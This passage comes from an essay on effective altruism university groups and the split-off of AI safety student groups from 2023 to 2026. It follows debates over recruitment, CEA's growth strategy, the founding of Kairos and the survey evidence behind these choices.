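Six weeks later, on 4 August, Banerjee (2023), a former president of Columbia's EA group, challenged the idea that EA groups teach people to compare problems carefully. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, he wrote that every highly engaged EA member he knew had settled on AI safety, except some who had come to EA already committed to animals or trained in biology. He thought few of them, including the exceptions, had compared the problems rigorously.

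His own conversion had been quick. Three months after he got involved, the organizers had pointed him to a conference in San Francisco and a retreat for people building the longtermist community. Nearly everyone he met at the retreat told him AI safety was the top priority, and he went home believing it. Several months later, he decided he had been "duped". By then he had noticed that people in EA welcomed his new view without asking for reasons, but expected him to defend himself when he began to doubt it.

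Banerjee admitted that he later did the same to others. At the end of an introductory course, he asked his five participants which problem was most pressing. Two chose AI safety, two global health and one climate change. He urged the two who had chosen AI safety, neither of whom had a background in AI, to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses, and did not follow up with the other three. He thought the course itself filtered people in a similar way. Students who liked the early weeks on global health and animals but rejected the later ones on existential risk tended to leave, so each new set of organizers was more focused on AI than the last.

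He thought retreats made this worse because newcomers spent days hearing confident arguments with no time to look up counterarguments. He also called his pay as an organizer "outrageous" and wanted funders to pay only students who needed the money, or to cut the rate to about $15 an hour. He proposed courses on cause prioritization in which members would write out their own reasoning.

Banerjee's evidence came mainly from one university, with some from conversations with organizers at other selective ones, and he said his tone was more aggressive than he had intended. He also suspected that he overestimated facilitators' influence, since people who become highly engaged may have had similar views from the start. One commenter replied that two out of five hardly showed groupthink, and another asked whether students also needed a background in climate science to prioritize climate change. An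 organizer at the University of Waterloo recognized none of the problems, but that group ran no introductory course and paid nobody. Another organizer reported an experience almost identical to Banerjee's, in an EA club that had in effect become an AI safety club.

Will, another commenter, suggested that this might happen even where organizers mean well, because new AI safety researchers are much easier to count than people who have thought deeply and reached their own conclusions.

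McCurdy replied as the leader of CEA's university groups team, but said she did not intend to speak for CEA as a whole. She told Banerjee that her team had been following these problems for some time and that he was "certainly not alone". In interviews, her team gave applicants several counterarguments to see whether they understood the ideas they said they believed. The team most often turned groups down because, roughly, their organizers agreed with EA ideas without understanding them. It advised these organizers to read more and apply again. She conceded that the screening made mistakes and that the team sometimes admitted people who were still learning important arguments.

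McCurdy apologized about retreats, because Banerjee had attended one of her team's summits. She disagreed that retreats work mainly by weakening people's judgment, and said they give students time to think about large questions and meet people who have acted on the answers. Her own first retreats had been intense, and she had often felt she didn't belong, but she didn't regret them. She had been glad to have another community to go back to, and recommended that others have one.

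On pay, she pointed out that Open Philanthropy ran the main fellowship without CEA's involvement. Organizers now had to request CEA's smaller stipends, and her team was considering ending them. She was sympathetic to paying according to need but thought need was hard to track. As a student she had worked several part-time jobs, so being paid to run her group had freed up her time. She declined the money in her last semester, when she no longer needed it.

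McCurdy's answer on reasoning dealt mostly with how her team chose organizers, but Banerjee's complaint was about what happened to members afterwards. An organizer who understands every counterargument can still give most attention to the students who choose AI. If that is common, two of the arguments in McCurdy's June post conflict, because an EA group that sends nearly all its keenest members into AI safety is good evidence that EA groups produce AI safety workers but does little to keep options open. A student who joins an AI safety group at least knows from its name what the organizers think is important.

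Will's proposed remedy was an AI safety movement separate from EA. He thought AI deserved far more resources but feared it would end up "eating EA". He also thought EA would be freer to consider other answers if AI safety had its own institutions. McCurdy wrote that she was "personally quite compelled" by many of his points. One commenter objected that people who had come to AI safety through EA principles belonged in EA, and that EA should invest more in its fundamentals instead. The commenter also asked what a separate movement would look like in practice, and someone suggested AI safety conferences, local meetups and university groups.

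## What CEA did and what McCurdy said, 2023 to 2026

In June 2023, the same month as McCurdy's post, Rob Gledhill wrote in *Why EA community building* that he hoped AI safety groups would keep growing, because the most direct way to get people to work on AI safety is to talk to them about it. But his team, CEA's groups team, was "at an EA organisation, not an AI-safety organisation", so he saw the new groups as partners that CEA could share data and lessons with.

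Gledhill thought this would be good for EA too. He suspected that people who identify with EA trust each other too readily and don't take outsiders' ideas seriously enough. He therefore wanted them to be a large minority among those working on the most important problems, not an overwhelming majority.

He also wanted EA groups to adapt. An EA group adds less by attracting a machine learning student if an AI safety group recruiting in the same area would have reached that student anyway. He advised organizers to say early on that AI safety was many people's best guess about the most important problem, to admit that the guess could be wrong, and to hold more courses and fewer socials. One commenter asked why anyone would keep funding EA in general if the money came mainly from an interest in AI safety. Gledhill replied that people who aren't suited to AI safety can still make the world substantially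 better.

### From mentoring to a separate organization

In its review of that summer, CEA wrote that it was considering a track for AI safety organizers. It then tried one for two semesters in its Organizer Support Program (OSP), matching them with experienced mentors. It also invited the organizers to its summits.

CEA hired Agustín Covarrubias, previously a software engineer at the research organization Rethink Priorities, to turn this work into something independent. Covarrubias (2023) explained in *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support* that CEA had stepped in because no established organization supported the dozens of AI safety groups. Until recently, CEA's groups team had worked almost entirely with EA groups.

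Covarrubias first wanted to give AI safety organizers everything that EA organizers already had, starting with a website of advice. Other kinds of support would have to be new, because AI safety groups have to teach technical skills and need different publicity, and the field's needs change quickly. OSP was publicly tied to EA, and he thought he would need a separate brand to reach organizers outside EA. He planned to spend the first month with the Harvard, Stanford and MIT groups, learning from them and winning their support, and to make the project independent of CEA within about six months.

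On 8 April 2024, Covarrubias, McCurdy and the groups team advertised for a co-founder. In the advertisement, CEA called AI safety groups "among the most promising fieldbuilding efforts" and gave two reasons for separating. First, AI safety groups had mostly copied EA groups, and early evidence, which CEA did not describe, suggested that some of the methods didn't transfer well. Second, AI safety groups were "not inherently linked to EA", so an independent organization could reach more potential organizers. Jeyapragasan's earlier report that AI safety drew many students who ignored EA supports the second reason.

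Some organizers had their own reasons for wanting distance from EA. In August 2024, about 15 organizers met and voted on whether it was fine to hold joint socials with a campus EA club. Nine voted no and three or four voted yes. Some worried that EA would put off students curious about AI, or that its reputation would affect how people saw their groups, while others valued the motivation that EA members brought.

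The new organization, Kairos, launched on 25 October 2024, according to Covarrubias, its co-director. Longterm Wiki's *Kairos Project* lists an $886,285 grant from Open Philanthropy to Kairos that month for advising, workshops, residencies and mentoring.

Funding was divided the same way. When Open Philanthropy passed EA group funding to CEA, it kept funding AI safety groups itself but stopped paying their part-time undergraduate organizers. In July 2025, it handed most of its AI safety group funding to Kairos because it thought organizers needed more active support than it could give. In *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, Covarrubias and Topaz (2025) announced a single programme of money and mentoring to replace Open Philanthropy's fellowship and Kairos's own version of OSP. EA organizers could now get both money and mentoring from CEA, and AI safety organizers could get them from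 Kairos.

### CEA's principles-first policy

CEA's commitment to EA groups was also a matter of policy. Zach Robinson, who became its chief executive in February 2024, wrote that year that CEA would remain "principles-first", promoting EA's approach to the question of how to do good rather than one answer to it. He thought work on particular causes could be just as valuable and wrote that "both should exist", but he was focusing on the principles.

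Robinson gave his own career as an example. A friend tried for years to interest him in AI safety without mentioning EA, and failed, so an AI safety group might never have attracted him. He began to take AI safety seriously only after he took a job at Open Philanthropy and spent many hours with people who shared his values but disagreed with him about AI.

In practice, CEA was not neutral between causes. About 43 percent of the main-stage content at its large conferences in 2023 was about existential risk. A third covered several causes or none in particular, and existential risk made up 64 percent of the rest. Robinson expected AI safety to keep getting more attention than any other cause, though he sometimes worried that this could go too far. He also worried that CEA tended to defer to experts it had chosen to invite to its own meetings. One commenter argued that a principles-first organization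 should never judge community builders by which causes their recruits choose, and that funders who want to recruit for existential risk should say so.

### McCurdy's talk in Boston

In *Rekindling the Fire*, a talk at the 2024 EA Global conference in Boston, McCurdy said she had spent two years questioning whether to stay with EA groups. The collapse of FTX had shaken her, but she found the speed of AI progress "even more destabilizing", because public interest had made it possible to run AI safety groups and those groups were going very well. Working on EA had also come to feel "a bit low-status".

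After talking to people at CEA and in AI safety, McCurdy concluded that she wanted both kinds of work to exist and only had to decide which to do herself. She chose EA because she thought she was better suited to it and that it would be a shame if nobody put more energy into it. She had given organizers similar advice in 2023.

She had also spent much of the past year helping to set up what became Kairos, and she said it would be bad if anyone left thinking she was against groups for particular causes. But she thought people had "overcorrected" after the early successes in AI safety, and that EA groups now deserved a little extra effort. In 2023 she had been confused about which kind of group was worth more. She now had an opinion about where to add effort, which is a smaller claim than saying EA groups are better overall.

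She gave no figures for how many organizers had switched. She thought grantmakers were keener on EA groups than the people running them realized. Eli Rose of Open Philanthropy had told her that he had spent hundreds of hours studying what drives influential careers in AI policy, animal welfare and global health, and was surprised how often it was EA. She was also recruiting, since CEA was hiring when it published the talk.

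Engagement with CEA's programmes fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, which fits McCurdy's impression that people had lost interest in EA. But FTX had damaged EA's reputation, and CEA acknowledged that it had deliberately put off trying to grow in 2024, so it is unclear from the decline how much organizers' interest in AI safety contributed to it.

### The survey evidence

McCurdy cited two surveys. In one, the 2022 EA Survey run by Rethink Priorities, 36.8 percent of respondents said an EA group had helped them get involved in EA. The question was about joining the movement, so the answers are weak evidence of what people did afterwards.

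The other survey was more relevant, but Open Philanthropy had not yet released it. McCurdy reported that Open Philanthropy had asked people in high-impact careers to name the four most important influences on their path, and that university groups came first. She admitted that "not all of those groups were EA groups, but many of them were."

Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving has since published the results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. In 2023, 82 of 329 respondents (25 percent) listed a university group, the most common answer, followed by 80,000 Hours (20 percent) and EA conferences (12 percent). McCurdy had the ranking right, but the survey covered a narrower set of people than she suggested. Respondents were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and some were only starting their careers. The ranking leaves out people who went from a student group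 into global health. Bergal also warned that her team had found respondents partly through organizations that recruit for the field, and that people answering a funder's survey may think first of what the funder supports.

The published results don't separate EA groups from AI safety groups. But Bergal wrote that the survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, and students founded the first AI safety groups only in 2022, so most of the 82 respondents probably had EA groups in mind. That makes the survey better evidence of EA groups' past success than McCurdy's caveat implies. It is weaker evidence about which kind of group a student should run now, because Bergal thinks people have become more likely to come to AI safety directly than through EA.

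Bergal also published accounts from people whose work she admired, which she admitted were partly cherry-picked. They describe both EA groups and AI safety groups. Catherine Brewer, who now makes grants in AI governance, argued about AI safety with friends from Oxford's EA group and estimates that people there led her to take it seriously perhaps six months sooner. Adam Kaufman made most of his close friends through the Harvard AI Safety Team and credits a conversation at one of its retreats for his job at Redwood Research. Gabriel Wu became the Harvard group's director after earlier organizers graduated, and later joined OpenAI to work on alignment. His account is some evidence against McCurdy's worry in 2023 that AI safety groups might not outlast their first organizers.

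### Growth at CEA

According to her CEA biography, McCurdy moved from Head of Groups to Director of Community Growth early in 2025, and in the new role she ran CEA's groups, courses and online teams. CEA had just made growth the centre of its strategy for the next two years.

Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026) reported in *CEA is growing again* that engagement rose by 20 to 25 percent in 2025, against targets of 7.5 to 10 percent, while CEA's total spending hardly changed. Engagement here includes everything from clicking a link in a newsletter to attending a large conference. CEA supports university groups through a standard programme for many groups and a pilot with closer support at selected top universities.

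| | Standard support, 2024 | Standard support, 2025 | Pilot universities, 2024 | Pilot universities, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at introductory events | about 1,000 | about 1,500 | 205 | 638 |
| People who finished an introductory course | about 650 | about 700 | 113 | 235 |
| Highly engaged members | about 200 | about 275 | 36 | 84 |

Some of the growth percentages that Li and colleagues gave for these counts are too high. For example, they reported the rise from 113 to 235 as 209 percent, but it is 108 percent. CEA also supported more groups in 2025, so the totals don't show that a typical group grew.

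The pilot universities improved most. Elsewhere, many more people came to a first event, but only slightly more finished a course. The figure of about 700 roughly matches what CEA's new groups alone achieved in 2022, which suggests that 2025 was partly a recovery. CEA counted Stanford's EA group among those it had revived. In 2023, McCurdy had cited EA groups' longer record in their favor, but Stanford's group, one of the best known, had needed rescuing twice in about six years.

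In a reflection drafted in early 2026, McCurdy wrote that she had used much of the groups team's time for growth work and that "the Groups team suffered". She found this hard because she thought groups were extremely valuable, but she stood by the decision. She wrote that the team would not have had a plan for growth otherwise, and that a priority that requires no sacrifice isn't much of a priority. CEA also ended the advice and other non-financial support in its grants programme for community builders. McCurdy agreed with that choice too, but acknowledged that "something real is being lost".

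McCurdy herself had meanwhile become more enthusiastic about EA groups. In 2026 she called running one among the most impactful things a student can do, citing the 15 former members of her own group who worked on catastrophic risks. She wrote that many had found influential jobs within two years. An AI safety group would have had less reason to recruit two other former members of her group, a researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell and the head of one of the largest global health organizations connected with EA.

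### Besceli's criticism and McCurdy's departure

Harri Besceli, who worked on CEA's groups team from 2016 to 2021 and later at the EA Infrastructure Fund, argued in 2026 that pursuing growth was damaging EA. He thought community builders had become so good at leading people to particular careers that "How can I do the most good?" was no longer an open question. In his view, people who shared EA's principles but not its usual conclusions felt less welcome and left. Growth sped this up, he argued, because people who already agree are easier to engage.

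Besceli drew partly on a mistake of his own. From 2018 to 2021 he had managed CEA's grants to community builders and had judged them mainly by members who went on to potentially impactful jobs. This gave organizers a reason to push members towards careers CEA would recognize, even when their advice was supposed to be impartial. He couldn't say how much this had affected them. He thought that if the real aim of growth was to get people into AI safety, it would be more honest to recruit for it directly.

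McCurdy, replying as head of CEA's growth work, wrote that the answers weren't obvious and that either course had real downsides. She agreed that EA should remain a question, but wrote that "a question that never gets acted on doesn't help anyone". She argued that measuring action helped CEA see whether people were using the ideas, although every measure had flaws. She asked for evidence of where CEA's work was harming the community.

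In her reply, she explains why CEA measures action, but she doesn't address Besceli's concern that measuring it changes the advice people get. He thought counting career changes was more distorting than counting attendance, and CEA was moving towards counting career changes. It planned to focus its growth on the number of people making significant contributions, for example by changing careers. It already used LinkedIn to count people in high-impact jobs who had recently taken part in its programmes, about 2,700 in 2025. Li and colleagues said they did not credit CEA with all of these careers and used other evidence alongside the count. The main problem with Besceli's old system was that groups' funding depended on the numbers, and Li and colleagues did not say that any group's funding depended on this count.

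Later in 2026, McCurdy announced that she was leaving CEA, where she had spent her entire full-time career. She called the decision bittersweet, wrote that she still loved EA and was excited about CEA's direction, and did not name a new job. CEA planned to make her successor responsible for its conferences as well.

### McCurdy's 2023 plan and the groups of 2026

AI safety groups have spread well beyond the 5 to 15 leading universities in the plan McCurdy outlined in 2023. There were about 70 groups by autumn 2024. A year later, Kairos was supporting 65 organizers at 51 universities in 11 countries. Kairos (2026) reports that the number has since passed 100 a semester, up from 15 when the programme was new.

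AI safety groups are still unevenly spread across universities. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, a Kairos-funded project to find students who could start them, counts groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities. Its list of priority universities includes Duke, Pennsylvania and New York University, but not Harvard, MIT, Stanford, Berkeley or Carnegie Mellon, so the universities McCurdy probably had in mind seem to have groups.

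She had also wanted these groups to have part-time or full-time staff. There is less evidence of that, because much of the new staff works at Kairos itself. Kairos had three employees in January 2026 and now has 12, after Coefficient Giving gave it $50 million for two years. The money also pays for research mentoring, workshops and a programme for starting new organizations. Kairos plans to support student groups by funding regional organizers who each serve several universities, which requires fewer staff than McCurdy's approach.

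The EA groups in her plan are harder to assess. She wanted them at the same leading universities, and CEA's pilot now aims for that. By 2026–27, CEA wants each pilot group to have at least 50 people finish an introductory course and 8 become highly engaged every year. It also wants the pilot groups to try working with groups for particular causes. Few EA groups have their own staff. In her Boston talk, McCurdy could name only Oxford and Cambridge as universities with full-time organizers.

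Kairos has identified about 80 people who took full-time AI safety jobs after its programmes. That figure isn't comparable to CEA's 2,700, which covers every cause and includes people who already had their jobs when they first came to a CEA event. The time people take to reach these jobs can be compared, but only roughly. McCurdy told her Boston audience that about two years often pass between a group's efforts and a member's high-impact job. Kairos now estimates a delay of five to nine months for its most promising participants, partly because more of them are leaving university or well-paid jobs to work on AI safety. Many of these participants were probably interested in AI already, so an average EA group would seem slower even if its work were equally good. But a student who expects dangerous AI within a few years has more reason to care about the difference than McCurdy's audience did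 in 2023.
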